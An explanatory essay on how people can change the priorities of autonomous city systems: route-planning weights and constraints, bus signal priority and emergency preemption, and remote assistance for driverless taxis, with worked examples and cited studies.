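# How people can change the priorities of autonomous systems in cities

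## What it means to change an autonomous system's priorities

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses actions without step-by-step human direction. Cities already have many, including traffic signals that respond to sensors in the road, driverless taxis, and thermostats that follow the price of electricity. Their aims often conflict, as when a green light for one street means a red light for another. A priority is a rule or number, chosen beforehand by a person, that determines which aim gives way. People can usually switch such a system off, but changing its priorities means changing that rule or number while the system keeps running.

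Lupetti, Smit and Cila (2018) explore what it means to change an autonomous system's priorities in *Near Future Cities of Things*, through a story set in Amsterdam in 2040. They use design fiction, which describes invented products in a story so that people can debate them before anyone builds them. Agathe, an eighteen-year-old student, rides a driverless bus to university, which takes about half an hour. Software chooses the route based on the passengers' destinations and the traffic, and at rush hour some buses go slowly while others go fast. She never knows which kind she is on. Some passengers leave home early in case their bus is slow, and others have started working on board. Her mother asks whether she could pick a faster bus when she is really in a hurry. Agathe answers that she could not, because "Everybody would prefer the fast one, don't you think?"

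Lupetti and colleagues use the bus to illustrate priority, one of five themes in the paper. They contrast it with the "price of anarchy", a known problem in traffic planning. If all travellers take the route that suits them best, the total travel time can be longer than a central planner could have achieved. The fictional bus has the opposite fault, because the network runs efficiently but a passenger misses a call as a result. Lupetti and colleagues ask whether people can accept a machine's judgement over a human one, and if so when and why. They also ask, "Can humans alter the priority of things?" If so, they want to know which design features make it possible and what might follow. They leave these questions for future research. Since they built and tested nothing, the story is evidence only that the problem is easy to imagine.

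In July 2026, Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia began carrying passengers in self-driving vans in Hamburg. Popa (2026) reported in *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* that the service would start with up to five vans, each with a safety monitor on board, and that strangers travelling the same way may share a ride between fixed virtual stops. Moia's customers do not choose their van. A rider may see one around the corner and get another because, according to Moia's help page, the nearer van may have no free seats or may need a detour to reach the next stop, and the algorithm also takes fellow passengers' trips into account.

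### Objectives, weights and constraints

Operations researchers call the planning task behind such a service the dial-a-ride problem. Hewa Pathiranage and Neumann (2026), in *Adaptive Operator Selection in Bilevel Large Neighborhood Search*, state it for electric driverless vehicles. Their program searches for the set of routes with the smallest value of

$$w_1 T + w_2 R$$

where $T$ is the fleet's total travel time and $R$ is the passengers' total excess ride time, meaning the minutes each of them spends on board beyond what a direct trip would take. The whole expression is the objective, the quantity a system tries to make as small (or, in other cases, as large) as possible. The numbers $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights, and they fix how much one aim counts against the other. Only their ratio matters. Doubling both doubles the score of every plan and leaves the ranking of the plans as it was.

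A constraint is a limit the system may not cross, whatever the weights are. In the same model, no vehicle may exceed its capacity, run its battery flat, or visit a charger with passengers inside, and no passenger's ride may last longer than a set maximum. A plan that breaks one of these limits gets no score because the program does not count it as a solution.

*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing approaches to machine ethics settle their rules and priorities at design time, and that this is a mistake because the people affected disagree with each other and change their minds later. Its main example is a hypothetical drone that monitors the environment. Aviation safety rules stay fixed, but the balance between good data, the neighbours' privacy and undisturbed wildlife may shift with the season, the place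 and the mood of the community. The paper proposes that designers leave "empty slots" for preferences that arrive at runtime, while the system is operating, and specify in advance how the system will take them in. Although this is only a research agenda, its distinction between fixed limits and the priorities that can change within them is useful. That distinction is not the same as the one between constraints and weights. A maximum ride time is a mathematical constraint, for example, but a bus company may have chosen it for convenience and could change it tomorrow.

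### Five ways to intervene

"Changing what the bus does" covers at least five different acts, and they leave very different amounts of the decision with the software.

| Intervention | On Agathe's bus | What the software still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Someone presses a button and the bus pulls over | How to halt safely |
| Taking manual control | A person steers, on board or over a remote link | Little or nothing |
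| Assigning a new task | A dispatcher adds a stop at the hospital | How to get there |
| Reweighting | Someone makes an urgent passenger's minutes count for more | The whole plan, under new weights |
| Adding or lifting a constraint | The city closes a street to buses, or reopens it | The whole plan, within new limits |

Law has so far been more explicit about taking decisions away from a machine than about changing how it makes them. Under the European Union's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. "Intervene" may include changing a weight, but the text does not require it. Without such a change, an overseer who rejects the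 bus's route at ten past eight will get the next route from the same objective, and the same passengers will be worst off.

Changing the weight an autonomous system gives to a priority affects every plan until somebody changes it back, whereas adding a stop affects only one trip. Hardly anyone can tell from the number alone what a new weight will do to Tuesday's routes, and this is even harder in some learned systems, where the weight is one more input to a trained agent. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) offers a design pattern in which people create experimental branches from the currently authorised goal and use simulations or prototypes to explore where each alternative leads. The branches are kept separate from the running configuration, so that discussing a preference never silently changes the machine. For example, a bus company could replay last week's requests under a new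 weight and see who would have arrived late. The paper identifies two drawbacks. Comparing alternatives takes time, and whoever selects and presents them can influence what people end up preferring.

Constraints are probably the kind of intervention that ordinary people know best. *Designing Human-Machine Interactions in the Automated City* (Tomitsch and Hoggenmueller, 2024) describes a 2016 experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which people set temperature boundaries for their homes and a program scheduled the energy use based on the temperature and the electricity price. Users were unsure how the system worked, and some came to engage with it less and left control to the program. People who are given a control may not keep using it. There is a similar change in the fiction, where Agathe notices that her fellow passengers no longer seem to mind the bus.

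### Who intervenes

In *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems* (2002), Scholtz sorted the people around a robot by what they may do to it. A supervisor monitors the robot and passes problems to the right person. An operator adjusts parameters in its control mechanism or drives it remotely, and a mechanic adjusts its hardware. A teammate may give it commands that suit the current situation, but these should not change the nature of the mission. A bystander only shares the space and needs some idea of how the robot will behave.

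This works well for a robot with one owner and one mission, but ownership and purpose are less simple for a city bus. Tomitsch and Hoggenmueller point out that urban applications often have no clearly defined user group. For example, an automated vehicle has to take account of its passengers as well as pedestrians, cyclists, motorbike riders and other automated vehicles. For city systems, it makes more sense to group people by their stake in the system.

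The user is the passenger, who ordinarily controls only the task (the destination). The operator, meaning the company or public body that runs the service, can change any weight. Public officials tend to act through constraints, for instance by closing a street. A bystander, such as a cyclist next to the bus, has at most something like the pedestrian push button, which Tomitsch and Hoggenmueller cite as an early way for people to manipulate an automated cycle. A resident of a street the bus uses at night may never board it, and usually has no control over it beyond complaining to the council. Autili and colleagues similarly distinguish people who interact with a system from people it represents and people it affects.

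One person can hold several of these positions and want different things in each. A resident may want the bus to pass the house slowly at midnight but, as a passenger, want it to go faster at eight. A design that lets "people" change the weights is therefore vague unless it specifies who can change which weights, and by what procedure. Specifying this still leaves open who is responsible for the result.

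### The urgent passenger

For example, software might have to choose between two routes for a bus with 21 passengers, one of whom is in a hurry. Route A takes a total of 370 minutes of the other 20 passengers' time and 30 minutes of the urgent passenger's. Route B takes 402 minutes of the others' time and 18 of the urgent passenger's. If the software counts every minute equally, it picks Route A, because the total is 400 minutes rather than 420.

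Now give the urgent passenger's minutes a weight $w$ and leave everyone else's at 1. Route B has the lower score when

$$402 + 18w < 370 + 30w$$

which is to say when $w$ exceeds 32/12, or about 2.67. The fraction is easy to read: the others lose 32 minutes so that one person can save 12. Anyone who sets the weight at 3 has declared, knowingly or not, that this is a fair trade.

| Weighting | Route A | Route B | Choice |
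|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 1 | 400 | 420 | A |
| Urgent passenger at 3, others at 1 | 460 | 456 | B |
| Everyone at 3 | 1,200 | 1,260 | A |

The last row shows the arithmetic behind Agathe's answer to her mother. If the bus has an "I'm in a hurry" button and pressing it is free, everybody presses it and all the weights rise to 3. Since everyone has claimed the same priority, the bus still takes Route A.

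Raising every passenger's weight equally does not give any passenger priority over another. If the objective also includes the operator's costs, though, it makes those costs relatively less important. Fang and Ma (2025), in *A hybrid large neighborhood search algorithm for the integrated dial-a-ride problem*, simulated this for electric on-demand buses that connect with two fixed transit lines, with 100 customers in a square 16 kilometres across. They held the weight on bus time at 1 and raised the weight on customers' travel time from 0 to 2.5. The average trip, not counting waits, fell from 23.1 to 19.7 minutes, while total bus travel time rose from 1,885 to 2,056 minutes and the number of buses in use rose from 31 to 33. Passengers who all demand priority can therefore get better service if the company will pay for it.

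Somebody therefore has to ration the priority, and asking people how urgent their trips are will not work. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) bases this claim on a theorem that Hylland proved in 1980. The theorem covers rules that choose once among three or more outcomes, using what people report about their own preferences. If honesty is always each person's best strategy, and the rule never picks an outcome when another would make someone better off and nobody worse off, then the rule is a "random dictatorship", which picks a person by lot and carries out that person's favourite outcome. A rule that tries to follow private urgency instead gives people a reason to report the maximum. The theorem does not strictly apply to the bus in the example, which has only two routes, but a real route planner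 has thousands.

A lottery is one way to ration, but it ignores urgency. Charging money is another. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, already sells a small version of what Agathe's mother wanted. Transport Topics' *Waymo Debuts $30 Invite-Only Membership With Faster Pickups* describes a monthly plan for frequent riders, and under Waymo's terms members get a relatively higher position when the company matches cars to requests. The plan is invitation-only because, as Electrek (2026) noted, Waymo has roughly 3,000 cars and could not offer priority to everyone without making the service worse for non-members. How much people will pay depends on their wealth as well as how urgent their trip is. Elokda and colleagues recall that New York only started charging drivers to enter Manhattan in 2025, some 73 years after the economist William Vickrey first proposed such pricing for the city's subway,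 and that the peak toll began at $9 instead of the proposed $15. Part of the resistance to the toll came from concern for poorer people who depend on driving in.

The alternative they favour is karma, a budget of tokens that nobody can buy or sell. People bid tokens for priority, and the winners give up tokens, which go back to the population. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) gives an example with three cars that keep meeting at intersections. The purple car is in a hurry and outbids blue by 6 tokens to 2. Later blue is in a hurry and outbids orange by 6 to 3, and then orange outbids purple by 6 to 1. Each driver goes first when in a hurry and gives way at other times. Drivers gain nothing by always pretending to be in a hurry, because they would run out of tokens. This depends on people using the system repeatedly. A commuter has a reason to save tokens for a morning when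 they are running late, but a tourist who will ride once does not. Equal budgets also give nothing extra to someone whose need is permanently greater, such as a person who travels to dialysis three times a week. An official would have to check that person's need and grant them extra priority.

### What a limit does that a weight cannot

Suppose the city keeps every weight at 1 but limits each passenger's trip to 25 minutes. This rules out Route A, which keeps the urgent passenger on board for 30 minutes. On Route B, the other twenty passengers average about 20 minutes each. If none of them exceeds the limit, the bus takes Route B, and nobody has to press a button or prove that a trip is urgent.

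The 25-minute rule gives the same result here as a weight of 3, but the two can differ when travel times change. If the others' total travel time on Route B rose from 402 to 460 minutes, a weight of 3 would send the bus back to Route A, because the weighted total would be 460 minutes for Route A and 514 for Route B. The 25-minute rule would still choose Route B, since the others would average 23 minutes and the rule doesn't count the time they lose. A weight sets how much delay to the others is acceptable for each minute the passenger saves, while a constraint applies however large that delay is. The rule also ignores urgency. It helps whoever would have the longest ride, so it would do nothing for a passenger in a hurry who faced 24 minutes on Route A. If the limit were 17 minutes, neither route would qualify, and either the operator would have to turn a passenger away or somebody would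 have to lift the rule.

Some models fall between weighting aims and setting strict limits. *An Enhanced Approach for the Dial a ride problem with drivers preferences* (2024) puts the number of requests served first. Its model finds the largest number the taxis could serve, then trades off the other aims by weights, letting them reduce that number by no more than 20 percent. Hewa Pathiranage and Neumann soften a limit instead. Because traffic is uncertain, one version of their model requires each pickup and drop-off to start on time only with a probability of at least $\alpha$, so someone has to choose a number even when setting a limit.

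Fang and Ma's simulations allow a rough comparison of a constraint and a weight on the same bus network. The constraint limits a customer's whole journey, including waits, to 1.5 times the direct trip by bus. In the baseline, the average trip takes 21.4 minutes. Either tightening the limit to 1.3 or raising the weight on customers' time from 1 to 1.5 reduces the average to 20.5 minutes. The tighter limit requires 36 buses and 2,232 minutes of bus travel, while the higher weight requires 29 buses and 1,934 minutes. Judged by average trip time, raising the weight is a much more efficient way to help passengers, even allowing for the extra minute or so they spend waiting.

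As Fang and Ma raised the weight, most customers' detours shrank, but some still reached the limit of 1.5. The objective counted time spent moving but not time spent waiting, so shortening the waits did not improve it. Only the constraint included waiting time, and only a tighter constraint would have guaranteed those customers a shorter journey.

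## Traffic signals that give way to buses and emergency vehicles

Traffic signals are probably the oldest widely used machines whose priorities people can change while they are running. A fire engine can turn the lights ahead of it green, which engineers call preemption. In many cities, a late bus can also hold a green light for a few more seconds, which they call priority.

Preemption interrupts the signal's normal plan. TxDOT, the Texas transport department, defines the railway version as a switch from normal operation to a special timing sequence before a train arrives. ITE's *Preemption and Priority* (2022), a set of training slides for traffic engineers, lists the drawbacks: the signal skips some greens, cuts others short, and then has to resynchronise with nearby signals. Priority adjusts the plan without interrupting it. The controller can give the bus a slightly earlier or longer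 green, or deny the request.

Some cities favour buses without requiring them to request priority. The Federal Transit Administration's *Signal Priority* page describes timing a row of signals to the average speed of a bus instead of a car. Engineers set this timing in advance, so it gives no extra help to a bus that is running late.

### From the request to the green light

California's transport department, Caltrans, counted nearly 500 signals with active bus priority on state highways in July 2024. According to its *Traffic Operations Manual* (2025), the bus finds its position by GPS, and software called a priority request generator estimates when the bus will reach the intersection and requests a green light for that time. In a central system, the request goes through the bus operator's control centre, which can compare the bus's progress with its timetable. In a local system, the bus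 sends the request directly to the intersection by radio or light, and the equipment there decides whether to grant it without the control centre.

Caltrans suggests that a bus should request priority only while it is in service, on its route, near the intersection and not loading passengers. Agencies also prefer to give priority to buses that are running late and to routes with many riders. Even a bus that meets these criteria should not normally get priority more than once every other signal cycle, where a cycle is one full round of greens.

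When two buses request conflicting green lights at the same time, a priority request server ranks them by class and, within a class, by level, with lower numbers first. In Caltrans' example, trains are in class 1 and buses in class 5, while an express bus has level 1 and a local bus level 5. Staff at a traffic management centre can configure the server remotely. If they swapped the levels of express and local buses, local buses would get priority over express buses without any changes to the buses or the traffic lights.

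Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026), the state's rulebook for signs and signals, recommends this order of priority when trains and emergency vehicles are involved: train, boat, fire engine or ambulance, police car, light rail, bus. The ranking depends partly on how hard a vehicle is to stop, so a freight train outranks an ambulance. If a train approaches while the signal is giving priority to an ambulance, the signal switches immediately to the railway sequence.

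The controller has two common ways to help a bus. If the bus would arrive just after the green ends, the controller extends the green by a fixed time, such as 10 seconds, or until a detector registers the bus entering the intersection. If the bus would arrive during a red, the controller shortens the other streets' greens to end the red sooner. Caltrans prefers extensions because they reduce delay more. A few extra seconds of green can save the bus from waiting through an entire red light, while an early green only shortens the wait. Where the bus has its own lane, the signal can also give it a separate green ahead of the cars.

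After giving priority, the signal returns to its regular timing plan. The standard that Caltrans uses for priority requests is meant to get neighbouring signals coordinated again quickly. Bus priority works best if the stop is on the far side of the intersection, because a bus that stops just before the light may still be loading when its extra green time runs out.

Bus drivers have very little say in signal priority. A local transit agency requests priority at a signal and pays for the equipment, but on California's state highways, Caltrans decides when to change the timing or turn priority off.

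### What a request cannot change

A signal controller groups the movements that can safely run together into phases, such as the two directions of one street. A request can start a phase early or extend it, but it cannot give a green light to two streams of traffic that would collide. California also requires signals to be designed so that two emergency vehicles on different approaches cannot preempt the same signal at once.

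The rules protect drivers more consistently than pedestrians:

| California rule | Bus priority | Emergency preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | Keeps its full length | Keeps its full length |
| Walk signal | Cannot fall below the standard minimum | Ends immediately |
| Time to finish crossing | Keeps its full length | May be shorter, or disappear |

A pedestrian who steps off the kerb on a walk signal can lose the time needed to finish crossing because a fire engine is coming. Ordinary cars on the street being crossed then get a green light too. NCUTCD (2013), a committee that proposes changes to the American signal rules, recommended allowing signals to cut the crossing time short only for trains and for boats at movable bridges. California's 2026 edition of the rules still allows it for emergency vehicles.

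Preemption can also go wrong without misuse. The Federal Railroad Administration warns of a "preemption trap", in which a badly timed special signal sequence leaves cars stuck next to the tracks, in the area they are supposed to clear. Engineers have to test this sequence as carefully as the normal signal plan.

### When a longer green is worth it

Suppose extending a green light saves a bus 35 seconds and delays 12 cars on the side street by 10 seconds each. With an average of 1.3 people per car, the delay totals 12 × 1.3 × 10 = 156 person-seconds.

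If the bus has 40 riders, the extension saves them 40 × 35 = 1,400 person-seconds, far more than the side street loses. With 3 riders, it saves only 105, which is less than the side street loses. The extension saves time overall only if the bus has at least five riders. The usual argument for bus priority, that a bus can hold many people, therefore applies only when those people are on board.

Some researchers use average passenger numbers instead of a live count. *SignalClaw* (2026), which uses a language model to write signal-control rules and tests them in simulation, assumes that every bus holds 30 people and every car 1.5 when it measures bus delay. By that measure, the bus with three riders would gain 1,050 person-seconds against a loss of 180. Averages are much easier to obtain than live counts, but using them helps empty buses as much as full ones.

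The benefit of giving a bus priority also depends on whether it is late. A bus with 40 riders that is running early may have to wait at a later stop for its timetable to catch up. Saving it 35 seconds then gives no benefit, but the side street still loses 156 person-seconds. A late bus with 3 riders may have 20 people waiting for it at later stops. If each of them also waits 35 seconds less, the gain rises from 105 to 805 person-seconds. A rule that gives priority only to late or full buses roughly approximates this calculation without knowing how many people are waiting at each stop.

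An agency may also give a bus rider's time more weight than a driver's, perhaps to persuade people to leave their cars at home. A weight of 1.5 is enough to let the bus with three riders through, by 157.5 to 156.

The sum leaves out the benefit to cars travelling beside the bus, which also get the longer green, and the delay to pedestrians waiting to cross the bus's street. It also counts each request separately. Caltrans warns that repeated priority can send more vehicles down a main road than the next signals can serve, creating queues that slow everyone, including the next bus.

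An ambulance with a crew of two and one patient would gain the same 105 person-seconds as the nearly empty bus, but almost nobody would refuse it priority for that reason. Counting people is a reasonable way to share out ordinary delay but not to decide about emergencies, which is a good reason to keep preemption separate instead of giving ambulances a very large weight.

### Signals that work out their own green times

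A conventional signal follows a timing plan that engineers based on the traffic they expected. An adaptive signal calculates its green times from the traffic its sensors detect, so that calculation has to account for the bus to give it priority.

Max-pressure control is one widely studied method. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, trace it to a 1992 method for routing data through radio networks. Every few seconds, each intersection computes a pressure for every phase:

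$$P = \sum c\,(q_{\text{up}} - q_{\text{down}})$$

The sum is over the movements in the phase. Here $q_{\text{up}}$ is the number of vehicles waiting to make a movement, $q_{\text{down}}$ is the average queue they would join, weighted by where drivers usually turn next, and $c$ is the rate at which vehicles can leave on green. The signal gives the green light to the phase with the highest pressure.

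Suppose 20 vehicles are waiting to go north, with 12 already queuing in the next block, and 14 are waiting to go east, with 2 queuing in the next block. If both streams can leave at the same rate, the signal compares the differences between these queues, which are 8 for north and 12 for east. The eastbound vehicles go first, although their queue is shorter, because the northbound ones have less room to move into.

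Varaiya proved in 2013 that this rule keeps average queues from growing without limit whenever traffic is light enough that some signal timing could do so. The proof assumes that the share of drivers turning at each corner never changes and that queues take up no road space, whereas real queues fill blocks and back up through intersections. The theorem also sets no limit on how long one car on a quiet side street waits, though some versions of the rule set a maximum time within which every phase must get a turn.

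One way to favor buses is to weight the whole difference between the waiting and downstream queues. A version called OCC-MP multiplies each difference by the average number of people per vehicle in the waiting queue. If one of the 20 northbound vehicles is a bus with 40 riders and the others hold 1.3 people each, the northbound average is about 3.2. North now scores about 26 and east 15.6, so the bus goes first. With 3 riders on the bus, north scores about 11 and waits. The bus needs at least 15 riders to go first in this example. The downstream queue still counts vehicles, because a full bus takes up no more road than an empty one.

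*Transit-MP* (2025) also weights buses and trams by their occupancy, and tests this method in a simulated network with seven tram lines and eight bus lines. Al Asif and colleagues explain that a bus that has not yet left the stop before the light adds nothing to the pressure, which avoids giving it a green it cannot use. Another design instead requires that at least one waiting bus get a green whenever any bus is waiting in a bus lane. This is simpler, but an empty bus can hold up a long queue of cars.

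Engineers have the same choice for pedestrians. One controller multiplies the number of people waiting to cross by a weight between 0 and 1, which an engineer picks, and adds the result to the pressure. Another leaves pedestrians out of the pressure but forces a crossing to open once it has been closed for a set time. In simulations, the weighted controller produced less total delay per person. The one with the time limit could accommodate more car traffic if the limit were long enough, but pedestrians would wait longer.

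A weight can also stop applying without anyone changing it. Al Asif and colleagues describe a controller for roads with separate cycle lanes that counts each bicycle as 0.22 of a car. When the queue of motor vehicles passes 85 percent of a set measure of fullness, the controller ignores bicycles. Cyclists who asked the city only about the 0.22 weight would not learn that the controller stops counting them when traffic is heaviest.

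Pittsburgh has used a different adaptive system, Surtrac, since 2012. *Smart Urban Signal Networks*, by Smith, Barlow and colleagues, explains that the computer at each intersection groups approaching vehicles into clusters and searches for the order that causes the least total delay. The computer can repeat the search every second. It also sends the computers at neighbouring intersections a forecast of the traffic heading their way, so they can plan beyond what their own sensors detect.

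The ordinary signal controller still enforces the minimum and maximum green times and the safe change from one phase to the next. Surtrac only divides up the time within those limits. Surtrac's settings are stored in a separate part of the controller's memory, which makes it easy to return the intersection to its original plan. During a long sensor or network failure, Surtrac can fall back on default green times.

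At first Surtrac minimised the delay of vehicles, so a full bus got no extra priority. Barlow and Kennett (2019), in *Optimizing for Everyone using Cooperative Adaptive Control*, describe a later version that lets a transit agency vary a bus's priority according to how full or late it is. Barlow worked for Rapid Flow, the company that sells Surtrac. In Quincy, Massachusetts, cameras count the pedestrians waiting at a crossing and the software includes them in its plan. The company was also helping to develop a phone app that lets blind and disabled pedestrians ask for more time to cross, which push buttons usually don't allow.

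*Adaptive Cities* (Gershenson, Santi and Ratti, 2016) distinguishes traffic lights that people supervise and can override from fully autonomous ones. Surtrac does not fit fully into either group. Nobody approves each green light, but people choose whose delay the system counts and can take it out of service.

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) describes a way to adjust that choice while the signals are operating. A single trained program accepts any bus weight from 0 to 1, and the researchers tested 11 weights in three simulated networks. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, both buses and other vehicles had shorter delays than under fixed timing or a conventional priority rule. The researchers also measured the average delay of the most-delayed tenth of the other vehicles. A city using such a program would need that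 figure, because a small increase in average delay can mean a very long wait for a few drivers on one side street.

### Results on real streets

The first Surtrac trial covered nine intersections in Pittsburgh's East Liberty neighbourhood. Smith and colleagues timed 13 drives around the 12 busiest routes under the old signal timings in March 2012, and 13 more under Surtrac in June. Weighted by traffic volume, average travel time fell by 26 percent, the number of stops by 31 percent and waiting time by 41 percent. But only eight of the 12 routes improved in each rush hour.

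These gains are large, but the team that built the system measured them on a few drives, three months apart, with no comparison neighbourhood. Traffic was about 5 percent heavier in June, which if anything made Surtrac's task harder. The team did not measure pedestrians' waiting times or the system's effect on buses. The results persuaded the city to expand Surtrac, which ran 50 intersections by 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Surtrac for the People* (2018). Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022) reported plans to equip nearly 150 intersections, partly to reduce bus idling.

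Max-pressure control has had fewer street tests. Al Asif and colleagues cite one field trial in which travel time was 4 percent lower than with well-optimised fixed timing. A related method generally shortened delays at seven intersections in India and Indonesia.

*Measuring the Impact of Bus Transit Priority* (Joyce, 2026) reports on a recent pilot in Boston in which buses spent 21 percent less time at red lights, met 5 percent more greens and travelled 8 percent faster. Speed would be expected to improve less than time at red lights, since buses also spend time at stops and in traffic. Joyce warns that a single measure can hide harm to other traffic. These three measures can do the same, because they cover only buses and leave out traffic on side streets. An older demonstration in Los Angeles, which Caltrans cites, cut bus travel time by about 25 percent.

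Caltrans's operations manual describes the effect of bus priority on other road users as minimal or even imperceptible, because each signal adjustment lasts only seconds. But it also warns that sustained delays can congest the corridor and the streets around it. Both can be true, depending on how many buses request priority and how busy the roads already are. An agency can find out which applies by measuring traffic on the side streets before and after it switches priority on.

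The case for emergency preemption depends less on this kind of counting. In *SignalClaw*'s simulations, emergency vehicles had 65 to 85 percent less delay than under max-pressure control without special treatment. Average delay for all traffic was mostly 10 to 17 percent higher than under the best general-purpose controller. Delay at signals is only part of response time, which also includes the minutes before the crew leaves the station. Simulated delays are also not evidence about crashes. Al Asif and colleagues list emergency vehicles as a gap in max-pressure research, including how signals should recover after one has passed.

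### Proving who is asking

If a traffic signal accepts any request in the right format, a private car with a transmitter can trigger it just as a fire engine can, and people have misused such systems to get green lights for themselves. California's rules help prevent this. Transmitters that use radio or light must be permanently mounted on the emergency vehicle or a building, and the equipment should be able to send an identification code. On state highways, a local agency also needs Caltrans' written permission to change the preemption equipment's programming.

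An identification code helps only if nobody can copy it. With proper authentication, the vehicle uses a secret key to prove that it is authorised, and a time stamp or counter prevents an old recording of its message from being accepted. Authentication does not show whether the vehicle is responding to an emergency, however. A fire engine returning from a call still has a valid key, so the system would also have to check the request against the dispatcher's records.

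Logging lets people find false requests later, though it cannot stop them. A useful log records the vehicle, the time, the intersection, and whether the controller granted the request. Staff can compare it with dispatch records to find misuse, or with bus timetables to see whether the "late buses only" rule is in force. Residents of a side street could use the same log to check how often they lost their green light and to which vehicles.

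Stricter checks will sometimes reject a genuine vehicle, for instance when its key has expired. A bus would then face one more red light. An ambulance crew can legally drive through the red light, but cross traffic would still be moving. An agency therefore has to decide in advance whether a signal should accept an emergency request that it cannot verify, and it can set a different rule for buses.

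## Robotaxis that take advice from remote staff

When a driverless taxi's software cannot interpret something on the road, it sends a question to a person in an office, who may be on another continent. The industry calls this person a remote assistant. The software can reject the assistant's advice, just as a traffic signal's controller can reject a late bus's request for a longer green light. This protects people from bad advice but causes trouble when the software rejects good advice.

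### Questions from the car

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how remote assistants advise its cars. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the sensors detect, and can rewind the video. In most exchanges, the car sends a question and the assistant answers it. If road workers have set out cones in an unusual pattern, for example, the question may be which lane the cones close. In harder cases, the assistant can request that the car use a particular lane or propose a path around an obstacle.

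The software stays in control while it waits for advice. It compares any suggestion with what the sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a remote assistant proposes a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross its path. If a car remains stuck, a roadside crew collects it.

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies about their remote staff. Most described similar arrangements. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only when the software finds a safe way to do so. Waymo told Markey that its assistants wait in a shared pool rather than watching over particular cars, and that each request goes to someone the company has certified for that kind of question. Most requests need no answer, because the software works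 out what to do before the assistant responds.

The car nearly always initiates contact with remote staff. If its software makes a mistake with high confidence, it doesn't request help, and the staff have no reason to check on the car.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for about every 43 cars. Roughly half the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The median one-way delay between car and assistant is about 150 milliseconds from the American centres and 250 from abroad. The full wait takes seconds because the assistant also has to look at the scene and respond.

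### What an assistant can change

California updated its rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a remote assistant as someone outside the driver's seat who can give a vehicle information or advice to help it continue its trip. The assistant can also give it "revised goals and/or tasks". A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time.

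In practice, "revised goals" seems to mean a new task for the car rather than a change in its priorities. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. This gave the car a new destination, but its software still worked out how to get there. The assistant did not change how the software weighs a pedestrian's safety against a passenger's time.

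A remote assistant's answer about cones changes even less, because it only supplies a fact. Waymo's engineers had already decided how cautious the car should be around cones and when it should request help. Nothing in the companies' letters suggests that an assistant can adjust those settings during a trip.

### Tesla's last resort

Tesla's staff can go further. Tesla's reply lists several direct commands, such as nudging the car a short way forwards or backwards and changing its destination. Passengers can also call for help. As a last resort, staff may drive the car remotely at up to 10 mph. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, although according to another part of the letter, the car must be stationary. The driving software must also grant access.

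Remote driving lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it, but it depends much more on a fast connection than giving advice does. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, a person steering a car at 10 mph is reacting to where it was about 1.3 metres back. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that such a delay can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a similar threshold for advice.

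| Company | Most that remote staff can do | Typical one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Propose a path, or prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100 to 140 ms |
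| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |

The missing figure for Tesla matters most because its staff are the ones who may steer. Waymo's 2 mph tool is for moving a stopped car from a fast road to the shoulder. As of February 2026, the company had used it only in training.

Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported in July that one of four new crash reports Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, concerned a "remote operator collision". One report is weak evidence of how risky remote driving is, especially as Tesla has not disclosed how often its staff take control.

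### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they often cross without help. Waymo told the city that its cars crossed 7,000 dark intersections that day without incident, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Sometimes, though, the software sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer.

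Waymo (2026) set out the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 pm Waymo started returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

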